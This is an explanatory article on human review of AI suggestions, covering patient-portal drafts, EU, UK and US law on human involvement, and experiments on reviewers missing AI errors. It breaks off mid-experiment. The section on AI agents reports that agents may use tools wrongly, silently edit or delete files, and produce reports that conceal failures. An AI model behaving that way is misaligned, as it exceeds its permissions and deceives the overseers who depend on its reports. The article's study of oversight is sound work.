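# Human review of AI suggestions: when it is needed and whether it is enough

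## What does it mean to review an AI suggestion?

In human review of AI suggestions, an AI system produces a recommendation, score, flag or draft, and a person accepts, changes or rejects it before anyone acts on it. Hospitals, courts, banks, employers and universities all use some version of this process. Any such output is an AI suggestion, and the person who checks it is the reviewer, even if they also use the system for their own work.

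Many hospitals run an online portal where patients write to their doctors, and some now let a large language model (software that generates text, such as ChatGPT) draft the reply for a clinician to review. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a 32-year-old woman who was taking a drug for acid reflux and was worried about constant nausea. The AI draft told her that the medication might require some adjustment in diet. The physician's reply asked whether she might be pregnant. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), the study behind the story, compared AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written, so it is safer to read the example as showing how far the draft was from a doctor's answer than as a record of a doctor editing it.

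In the workflow that Seegmiller and colleagues describe, the clinician edits the draft by deleting and adding text, then sends it. They name two ways this can go wrong: "unreliability", where the clinician has to rewrite so much that the draft saves no work, and "irresponsibility", where poor parts of the draft reach the patient unedited. Rubber-stamping is approving an AI suggestion without an examination that could have led to rejection. A doctor who glanced at the diet advice and pressed send would be rubber-stamping, as would a doctor who sent a draft unread, even if the draft was good.

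Clinicians reject and rewrite AI drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York and found that their overall use of AI drafts was 19.4%. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that drafts in live pilots almost always needed editing before they were sent.

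### In the loop, on the loop, and above it

The doctor who must press send is a human in the loop, because no AI suggestion takes effect until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, give industrial robots as an example of this. They study Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where an AI system shows recruiters a list of candidates for a vacancy. The recruiters are in the loop because they assess the list, search for more people themselves and carry the final responsibility for who gets a message.

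A patient portal could work either way. If the system answered questions about opening hours by itself while a nurse watched the outgoing messages, the nurse would be on the loop. The messages would all still go out while the nurse was at lunch, whereas a doctor in the loop would have to act before any message was sent.

Other people decide whether the hospital uses AI drafts, for which messages, with what audits, and when to switch the system off. Their role, in which they may never see a draft, is often called "human-in-command", a term that *Implementation Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence Translation Into Health Care Practice* lists beside the other two. The American Medical Informatics Association uses "human in the loop" more loosely, dividing it into a design loop, a clinical loop, a governance loop and a learning loop, which together cover nearly everyone involved. Here the phrase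 means only a person who must approve each suggestion.

People who set policy can see patterns across thousands of cases that no single reviewer would notice, but too late to help the woman with nausea. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* therefore proposes stricter oversight where clinical risk is higher. Under this proposal, an audit afterwards may be enough for administrative tasks, but decisions about diagnosis and treatment need a control point beforehand.

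### Checking a score, a draft and a chain of actions

Reviewing also involves quite different work depending on what the AI system has produced. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how review has become harder as systems moved from single predictions to long texts and then to actions.

When an AI suggestion is a single output, such as a score or a flag, the reviewer mainly has to establish whether it is correct. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, gave physicians recorded heart sounds along with an AI label, "normal" or "abnormal". The physicians could replay each recording as often as they liked, so they could reach an answer without relying on the AI system. A reviewer who sees only the label has nothing to check it against.

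A long draft usually has no single correct version. The reviewer has to compare each statement with the patient's record, because drafts from language models sometimes contain invented content stated as fact, and then judge whether the message suits this patient. The hardest part is noticing what is missing. The diet advice is faulty because it leaves out the question about pregnancy, even though every sentence in it may be true. Seegmiller and colleagues found that AI drafts were particularly weak in requesting more information from patients.

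The researchers compared drafts from three small language models with no special adaptation against replies by paid expert clinicians. On average, the drafts contained 26% of the experts' content, and only 7% of the drafts' content matched the experts' replies. When the researchers compared broad themes instead, such as "symptom questions" or "medical planning", those figures rose to 74% and 49%. So the drafts often covered the right kind of topic but with the wrong details. Some of the gap arises because doctors would not write identical replies either, and larger or adapted models may do better. Still, a reviewer who checks only that a draft is on topic would approve much that an expert would change.

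An AI agent, which carries out several steps on its own using software tools, needs another kind of check. For example, a patient portal agent might read a patient's message, look up her record, order a blood test, book an appointment and write to her. It could write a flawless letter but book the appointment at the wrong clinic. Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch such errors: agents may use a real tool with incorrect settings, silently edit or delete files, or produce reports that conceal failures. The reviewer therefore has to establish what the agent did, whether it had permission, and what each step changed, preferably before any step that can't be undone. The agent's own summary is weak evidence for this. The reviewer is also often the person who wants the task finished, which can create a conflict of interest.

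### Three purposes of review

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) gives practical, ethical and legal reasons why organisations want a person involved. Legal reasons aside, review can serve three purposes.

One purpose of review is to catch errors, such as asking a woman with nausea the wrong question. Another is to keep someone answerable. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* argues that patients should be able to identify who answers for a consequential AI-assisted decision, ask for human reconsideration, understand the reasons and obtain a remedy if the decision does avoidable harm. A third is respect for the person affected, or for the reader. A patient who writes to her doctor may reasonably expect that the doctor has thought about her message, and someone who reads a signed report may expect the same of the person who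 signed it.

An earlier trial illustrates that last expectation. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* reproduces an AI draft that ends with a notice that part of the message "was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by" a named person. The notice was in the draft before that person had reviewed it, so it would be true only if they then reviewed and edited the message.

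A review can serve one of these purposes without serving another. If a doctor sends a correct draft unread, no error reaches the patient, but the doctor cannot explain the advice and the patient has not had the attention she may think she had. An anonymous quality team might catch more errors than her doctor would and still leave her with nobody to ask. So the number of errors a reviewer catches doesn't show whether the review has fulfilled a duty to someone. The purpose of a review also affects its design. In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. It concludes that knowledge and control matter most where oversight exists to prevent ethically bad outcomes, and may matter less where the aim is only better performance.

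### Two tests of practical success

When oversight is meant to catch errors, Schlicker and colleagues propose that it succeeds if the person and the AI system together either perform better than the AI system alone or do no worse than the unaided person. A pair can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other. In an invented example, a doctor who classifies 75 of 100 heart sounds correctly without help works with two different AI systems.

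| Out of 100 heart sounds | With a strong AI system | With a weak AI system |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone: correct | 90 | 50 |
| Doctor alone: correct | 75 | 75 |
| Wrong AI labels the doctor corrects | 4 of 10 | 20 of 50 |
| Right AI labels the doctor wrongly changes | 12 of 90 | 5 of 50 |
| Doctor and AI together: correct | 82 | 65 |
| Better than the AI alone? | No | Yes |
| No worse than the unaided doctor? | Yes | No |

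The catch rate is the share of wrong AI suggestions that a reviewer corrects, and it is 40% in both columns. The false override rate is the share of right suggestions that a reviewer changes, and it is 13% with the strong system and 10% with the weak one. Accepting wrong suggestions is called over-reliance. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output and discount evidence against it. Rejecting right suggestions is called under-reliance. Most of the errors left after review come from over-reliance with the weak system (30 wrong labels accepted) and from under-reliance with the strong one (12 right labels changed).

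The arithmetic is general for yes-or-no tasks like this one. If the AI system is right in a share *a* of cases, the catch rate is *c* and the false override rate is *f*, then the pair is right in a share

*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

of cases. The reviewer improves on the AI system only if (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *af*. When the system is right 90% of the time, this means that the catch rate must be more than nine times the false override rate. The doctor in the example had no chance: having spoiled 12 right labels, even a doctor who caught all ten errors would have ended at 88. A very accurate system leaves the reviewer few errors to catch and many right answers to spoil.

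The word "either" makes the proposed standard rather generous. Both columns count as successes under it, although patients would do better without the doctor's changes in one and without the AI system in the other. The right test depends on what the hospital would otherwise do. It should compare the pair with the AI alone if it would let the system run unattended, and with unaided doctors if it would not use the system. If it could do either, the pair needs to pass both tests. In the experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, physicians working with the AI system did worse than the system alone while it was reliable, and worse than unaided doctors once it was not. Both tests, at least in this simple form, also count every mistake equally, whereas a missed heart murmur may do far more harm than a false alarm.

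### What a reviewer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the idea that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, and identify four conditions a person must meet to do that.

- **Causal power.** The reviewer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button; for a tool that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the reviewer can disregard the ranking and report problems. A broken stop button gives the reviewer only a "pseudo-option", and so does a workplace that ignores the reviewer's objections by default.
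- **Epistemic access.** The reviewer knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know which action would reduce it. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- **Self-control.** The reviewer can decide on a course of action and follow it through. Severe lack of sleep can remove this ability, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- **Fitting intentions.** The reviewer wants to do the job properly. A racist who overrides the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly has plenty of power and knowledge, and is useless as a safeguard.

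These conditions come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues do not say how much of each is enough in a given setting. The list is therefore better for finding what a failing review lacks than for certifying that a review is adequate. Sterz and colleagues also argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible. If they are right, when a hospital gives its doctors no real power to change a message, or no way of knowing when to change it, the doctors will catch fewer errors and the hospital will have a weaker claim that anyone is answerable for the ones they miss.

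A 2026 comment in *npj Digital Medicine* by Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen lists more managerial requirements. Clinicians need knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge its recommendations and the practical ability to intervene, according to *Comment*, a summary from Duke Health, the American health system that collaborated on the work.

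The two lists agree on knowledge and power. Van de Sande and colleagues divide power into permission and means, which is useful because a junior doctor may have an edit button and still not dare to overrule the system. They also list time as a separate condition, whereas Sterz and colleagues treat time pressure as something that undermines epistemic access and, in extreme cases, causal power. In practice, both views imply that reviewers need enough time. In a workshop run by Faas and colleagues, participants had 20 minutes to check AI marks on two exercises with 41 student answers each, or just under 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

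The *npj Digital Medicine* list has no direct counterpart to self-control or fitting intentions, probably because it focuses on what an organisation can build into the clinic. But an organisation also influences both. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who must guard against unfair hiring and also invite only the best candidates. These duties conflict if the only way to correct unfairness is to invite people who look less suitable on paper, and more time or a better override button will not resolve that conflict.

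*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* adds two requirements that apply to the patient portal. The clinician must be able to inspect the underlying clinical information and to work safely when the system is unavailable. The doctor replying to the woman with nausea must therefore be able to open her record beside the draft, and to answer her without a draft if necessary.

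## When does the law require a person to check?

No general rule in the EU, the UK or the United States requires organisations to have a person check every AI suggestion. The law requires a check in particular cases. In Europe, these requirements come from the EU's AI Act and from data protection law, and an organisation can comply with one and break the other. The AI Act works much like machine safety law, and requires that people can oversee an AI system if it could do serious harm. Data protection law focuses on the people affected by decisions, and restricts decisions a computer makes about them without real human involvement. The AI Act therefore aims mainly to catch errors and other risks, while data protection law also aims to ensure that someone is accountable for the decision.

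### What providers must build and deployers must staff

The AI Act divides oversight duties between the provider, which develops an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. If a bank buys a credit-scoring system from a software company, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. These duties cover only "high-risk" systems. Some of these are safety components of regulated products, and others belong to fields listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment, education (including some AI marking), migration and access to essential services. The European Commission has estimated that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

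Article 14 sets out the provider's duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider can build a safeguard into the system, or identify one for the deployer to put in place. Either way, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

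- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves oddly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it, with a stop button or something similar.

The list covers much of what Sterz and colleagues call causal power and epistemic access. It has no entry for time, and all of it applies only "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 14 also does not generally require a human in the loop. For some systems, it could be enough to have a person on the loop who has a good view of what is happening and a working stop button.

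Under Article 26, a deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also follow the provider's instructions for use (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 26*). Before using a high-risk system at work, an employer must also tell the affected workers and their representatives (European Commission, *Article 26*).

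Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Separate checks matter because a colleague who just countersigns the first person's conclusion adds little. But the requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. These are some of the settings where a false match can do the most damage, so the rule may protect fewer people than it seems to.

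None of these duties applies yet. On 8 July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules but did not change the wording of Article 14. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the Annex III fields and 2 August 2028 for AI systems embedded in regulated products. Many guides still give 2 August 2026. One of them, the IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, advised deployers to plan for that date unless legislators formally amended the law, which they then did. The mistake is easy to make because the old date is still correct for most other parts of the Act, as *Article 113* explains.

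### Who has to prevent automation bias?

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a psychological bias. They find little in the legislative history to explain why it names only automation bias. Their main criticism is that the Act requires awareness of this bias without settling who must prevent it.

Article 14 puts the duty on the provider, who controls the system's design, interface and instructions. But automation bias occurs in the deployer's workplace, as do many of its suspected causes: workload, tiredness, training, and whether reviewers have to account for their decisions. Article 26, which covers the deployer, does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts could still read the two articles together. If reviewers need "competence, training and authority", and the legislator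 thought automation bias important enough to name, then competent reviewers presumably need to know about it, and the deployer should make sure they do wherever it controls the causes. They claim only that this reading is plausible.

Being aware of the bias may also not be enough to prevent it. A provider might meet its duty, or think it had, by adding a warning to the manual that made reviewers aware of the bias but no less prone to it. Conversely, a deployer that halved its reviewers' caseload might reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier reject the view that the provider need only make awareness possible, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They conclude that if awareness turns out not to be enough, the duty would extend to proportionate, evidence-based measures.

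Even then, a breach would be hard to prove. A single wrong approval doesn't show that the reviewer was biased, since careful people also make mistakes, and re-running the process as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could look at what the reviewers had been told and check time stamps for signs of inattention.

Sometimes nobody can say what the unbiased decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier give a hiring example in which a provider treats its system as fair if it selects a minority group at a rate at least 80% of that of the most successful group. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system picks four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the system fails the provider's test. But the difference is only one person, and the reviewer may reasonably conclude that the selection was fair.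 The reviewer must also apply EU discrimination law, which has relied less on statistics of this kind. If the reviewer lets the list stand, it is very hard to tell whether they exercised judgement or showed automation bias.

A law that names only over-reliance may also lead providers to encourage too much distrust. A provider worried about Article 14 could design its system to cast doubt on its own output, so that reviewers override it more often. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the law's focus on over-reliance may reflect a choice to accept human error as long as power does not shift to machines. But the hypothetical doctor with the strong AI system already changed too many correct labels, and encouraging more overrides would probably have made the results worse.

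Part of an answer to Laux and Ruschemeier is in the Act itself. Article 14 allows the provider to identify safeguards for the deployer to implement, and Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions for use. If those instructions said that nobody should review more than 50 cases a day, a deployer who gave each reviewer 300 would breach Article 26. The Act can therefore regulate the deployer's workplace through the provider's instructions, but only if the provider includes such an instruction. A provider has little reason to make its product more expensive to use, and may know too little about the workplace to set a sensible limit.

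The European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises the EU institutions' own use of personal data, has gone further in practice. Its checklist on human intervention, described in DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), includes awareness of automation bias among the controls an organisation should run, alongside scenario-based training, decision logs and reviews after failures. The checklist is addressed to EU bodies and doesn't determine who is liable under the AI Act. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards that will accompany the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI systems, and bind deployers as well as providers.

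They also point out that a provider can avoid Article 14 by deciding for itself that a system in an Annex III field is not high-risk, for instance because the system is not meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper human review. Automation bias is a reason to doubt such assurances, since a tool intended only as support may still determine the outcome in practice. The Act does not allow this exemption for systems that profile people, so a typical credit-scoring system would not qualify.

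### Decisions that no person has really taken

Organisations that use automated decisions have had to comply with Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) since 2018. The article covers decisions about a person that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on that person. Cancelling a contract is a legal effect. The regulation's example of a similarly significant effect is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

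*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the exceptions. An organisation may take such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, she can obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

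Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a single click by an employee were enough to take a decision outside the article, any organisation could easily avoid it. The EU's data protection authorities ruled this out in guidelines of 2017, which say that human involvement must be meaningful and "not a token review". A decision that a person merely rubber-stamps therefore still counts in law as solely automated.

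The EU Court of Justice ruled on a related problem in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates credit scores for consumers. Banks use these scores when deciding whether to lend. The agency could argue that it had made no decision, and the bank could argue that its staff had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 can therefore apply to the company that produces a score as well as the one that acts on it.

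Laux and Ruschemeier read this ruling to mean that a decision is automated if the automated step was decisive for the outcome, even if the person at the end had real power to decide otherwise. On this reading, a bank could give its staff all the training and authority that the AI Act requires and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR, because its staff follow the score in practice. This seems right but incomplete, because a careful clerk who checks highly accurate scores will also agree with them nearly always. A regulator couldn't distinguish her from a clerk who never checks by looking at agreement alone, and would need to know what each of them did before agreeing.

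Breaking Article 22 can lead to a large fine. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the board of EU data protection authorities, reports that the Dutch authority fined Uber for deactivating drivers' accounts automatically. Uber's system suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and blocked them permanently if their ratings stayed low. The fine also covered Uber's failure to inform drivers properly. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber has appealed, and the courts may disagree with the regulator. *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions* (Biçer, 2026) reports that Uber called the fine "disproportionate" and said people are now involved in such decisions. If so, the next dispute may be about how much those people do.

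The authorities' guidelines read Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone complains. Rijo reports that the European Commission later tried to soften that reading. The July 2026 regulation that postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules amends the AI Act and two product-safety regulations, but not the GDPR. Rijo's October 2026 account still presents the original Article 22 as the law.

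### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

The UK inherited Article 22 from the EU and has since replaced it. New provisions under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect on 5 February 2026 and allow most significant automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards. It must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes this as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*.

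The new law also defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The parallel rules for police and other law enforcement bodies, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), use the same definition. Parliament put into statute roughly what the EU authorities had put in guidelines, but left "meaningful" for others to explain.

The ICO's latest explanation is a draft, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). For involvement to be meaningful, it says, a person should:

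- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should do this for every decision about a person, before the decision takes effect. The organisation should keep a record of what the reviewer did. Typing in the data doesn't count as involvement, and neither does designing the system, because the designer never sees the individual case.

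The ICO gives the example of a clocking-in system that flags an employee for repeated lateness. A human resources manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning, and the ICO counts this as meaningful human involvement. This is a fairly low standard, because the manager looks only at the data that produced the flag, and the ICO does not say that she asked the employee whether the clock was wrong or the trains were late. By contrast, a bank whose system raises customers' credit limits in real time has no meaningful human involvement if a person looks at a case only after a customer challenges it.

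The draft dates from 31 March 2026, and the consultation on it closed on 29 May. Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, published in August, reports that the final guidance was still pending. It also says that a statutory code of practice, which courts would have to take into account, is unlikely to take effect before 2027. Organisations may need to improve their practice in the meantime, because the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that they implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

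### A loan refusal approved by a clerk

Suppose a woman applies online for a loan of 10,000. A scoring system puts her below the bank's cut-off and recommends refusal. A clerk approves the recommendation, and the bank refuses the loan. The applicant's file contains no sensitive data. Whether a person made this decision depends on what the clerk was able to do and what the clerk did.

| What the clerk did | EU: solely automated? | UK, on the ICO's draft: solely automated? |
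|---|---|---|
| Saw only the word "refuse" and had no power to lend | Yes | Yes |
| Had the file and the power to lend, but confirmed the score without opening the file | Very probably | Yes |
| Opened the file, corrected a debt that the system had counted twice, weighed her income and rent, and still refused | Probably not | No |

The clerk who never opened the file may have all the competence, training and authority that Article 26 of the AI Act will require from December 2027. But the clerk's review was only a token one and the score determined the decision, so the bank took a solely automated decision under the GDPR. The decision would also count as solely automated under the ICO's draft, because the clerk ignored the data behind the recommendation.

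For the careful clerk, the answer in the EU is only "probably not" because of the 2023 SCHUFA ruling. If the bank's policy made it nearly impossible to lend to anyone below the cut-off, a court might find that the score had been decisive, no matter how long the clerk spent on the file. If an outside agency had supplied the score, the agency might also need its own justification under Article 22. The ruling does not bind UK courts, but the ICO's draft tells organisations to consider how heavily a decision relies on profiling.

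If the decision was solely automated, EU law prohibits it unless the bank can show that an exception applies, most likely that automation was necessary for the contract. UK law permits it for an ordinary loan without an exception, but the bank must provide the safeguards. The difference may be smaller in practice than it sounds, because an EU bank that relies on the contract exception must also let the woman obtain human intervention and contest the result.

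She is worst off if the bank wrongly treats the careless clerk's approval as a real decision. The bank will then tell her that a person has already decided her case, so the special rights to human intervention do not apply. Nobody has considered her application, and she can no longer make anyone consider it. A nominal reviewer can therefore leave her with less protection than an openly automated refusal would.

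### What turns nominal involvement into involvement that counts

Both tests require more than a person with the right job title clicking a button. The person's authority and the timing of the review also matter. A clerk who reads the file after the refusal has gone out can at best correct a decision that the computer made. The clerk must also have the applicant's data and some idea of how the system goes wrong.

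DLA Piper adds independence and time, which the ICO's five criteria don't name. It also describes how a workplace can undo a reviewer's formal authority. If a clerk can agree with the system in one click but has to write a paragraph to disagree, the recommendation becomes the default, and in a busy office the system soon makes the decisions in effect. A bank that wants its clerks' involvement to count should make agreeing about as much work as disagreeing, for instance by requiring a short reason for both.

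Laux and Ruschemeier think it is almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a human really made a decision, though records help a little. If a bank's log shows that a clerk confirmed 200 refusals in an hour, at 18 seconds each, the bank will struggle to argue that the clerk weighed every applicant's circumstances. Override figures are more ambiguous. As DLA Piper notes, reviewers may override almost nothing because the system is excellent or because they rely on it too much, so somebody has to examine a sample of the cases to find out which.

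Neither the AI Act nor the ICO's draft sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A clerk could meet all five of the ICO's criteria and still miss most of the system's errors, though how often reviewers do so has to be measured. Suppose instead that an expert team examines 5% of the bank's refusals each month and discovers that the system counts certain debts twice. The team might prevent more wrong refusals than a roomful of clerks, but the ICO would not accept its spot checks as meaningful involvement, because no person looked at the other 95% of cases. That rule is sensible if applicants are legally entitled to a human decision, but inefficient if the only aim is to reduce errors.

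### Three American rules

Three rules in the United States, one federal and two Californian, attach human review to particular kinds of decision.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical software as a device, but a federal statute exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions. One condition is that the clinician can independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that she does not have to rely primarily on it. The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026, explains how the agency interprets the exemption, but it is not binding. The exemption gives software makers a reason to explain the basis of their software's recommendations, but it does not require clinicians to review it. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images or signals, so an AI system that labels recordings of heart sounds would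 remain a device however well it explained its labels.

California's rule for health insurers, Senate Bill 1120, is much more direct. Since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, not an AI system, may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. That person must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. The law specifies who must decide and what they must consider, which is more than Article 22 does. It still lets insurers approve care automatically, which makes sense if the main worry is patients going without treatment.

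In September 2026 California also passed a law against AI-only firing. The state's privacy regulator has separate rules on automated decision-making technology, and Rijo reports that the duties they impose apply from 1 January 2027. The reach of any ban on AI-only dismissal depends on what a manager must do for the dismissal to count as the manager's own. If signing a letter written by the software were enough, an employer could comply without anyone considering whether the worker deserved to lose the job.

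## How many AI errors do reviewers catch?

In experiments, reviewers have missed anything from under a fifth to about four fifths of the AI errors that researchers showed them. The law sets no minimum catch rate, so an organisation that relies on review has to find out how many errors its own reviewers catch.

Most of the figures come from laboratories or online studies, because a hospital that uses AI drafts every day doesn't know which of them were wrong. In these studies, researchers plant known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the cases and count how many the reviewers correct. But the reviewers know they are in a study, no patient can come to harm, and the researchers usually plant far more errors than an AI system in real use would make. These experiments are therefore better evidence of which errors people miss than of how many they miss in everyday work.

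### Errors that reviewers let through

Biro and colleagues (2025) ran a simulation that closely resembled work in a patient portal. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that 20 practising primary care doctors from the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four drafts contained a serious error. One had a typo in a medicine's name, another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination, and a third failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

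PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* reports that 20 doctors caught, on average, about one third of the faulty AI drafts they reviewed. At least 13 doctors missed each error. Only one corrected all four drafts, and only five noticed the error in a reply about a child. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI system and 75% thought its drafts were safe to use.

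Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts without any edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth of the doctors must have edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that treated edits as a sign of careful review would have judged these doctors careful.

The experiment had only 20 doctors and four errors. Every doctor worked from a draft, so the experiment cannot show how many would have overlooked the blood clot if they had written the reply from scratch. Doctors also miss urgent signs without AI, so some of these misses may have had little to do with the draft.

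Wrong suggestions also mislead specialists doing the work they trained for. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers chose a suggested rating for each image, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to give the system credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

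| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is the catch rate, because a reader who gives the correct rating despite a wrong suggestion has caught the error. The most experienced radiologists caught more than twice as many errors as the least experienced, but still fewer than half. The middle column shows that readers in every group also gave a wrong rating to nearly a fifth of the images even though the suggestion was right, so the same people relied on the system too much in some cases and too little in others.

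Sánchez points out that 12 errors in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would make, and that the ratings had no consequences. The experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but it does not give the miss rate a hospital could expect in routine screening.

An AI system can also mislead reviewers by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues (2026), in which ten readers from the UK's National Health Service interpreted 60 breast examinations both with and without AI prompts. Where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors. But the same people also read the images without AI, a comparison that the experiment with patient messages lacks, and their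 results show that they could find many of the cancers they missed when the AI didn't flag them.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, tested whether errors in AI suggestions mislead doctors who have been trained to evaluate AI output. The 44 participants, all doctors in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that included this training. In the summer of 2025, they had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received the suggestions unaltered. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

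The doctors given some flawed suggestions scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the other group. Their leading diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. These averages understate the effect of a wrong suggestion, because half of these doctors' cases came with sound advice. If they did as well on those cases as the other group did, their leading diagnosis was correct in about 62% of the cases with flawed suggestions.

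As Sánchez notes, the trial cannot show whether the course helped, because all the doctors had taken it. The trial also had no group without AI. The doctors who received unaltered suggestions may have done well partly because the suggestions were good, so some of the difference between the groups could come from the other doctors losing that help rather than being misled. Qazi and colleagues attribute the difference to automation bias, which is plausible, but their design cannot separate automation bias from the loss of good suggestions.

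People also follow bad advice from other people. Sánchez cites an earlier experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or a human expert. Reviewers would therefore not necessarily be more careful if the advice came from a colleague.

### Failing to notice a broken system

Reviewers may also have to notice when a system that used to work has stopped working. Schlicker and colleagues tested this in their experiment with recorded heart sounds. Of the 48 participants, 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were resident doctors still practising under supervision, and only 11 were more experienced, though the paper describes them all as physicians.

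The researchers told all participants that the AI system had been 96% accurate in validation. Participants then classified 40 recordings in four blocks of ten. The AI label was right for nine recordings in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the fourth. In that last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was badly wrong.

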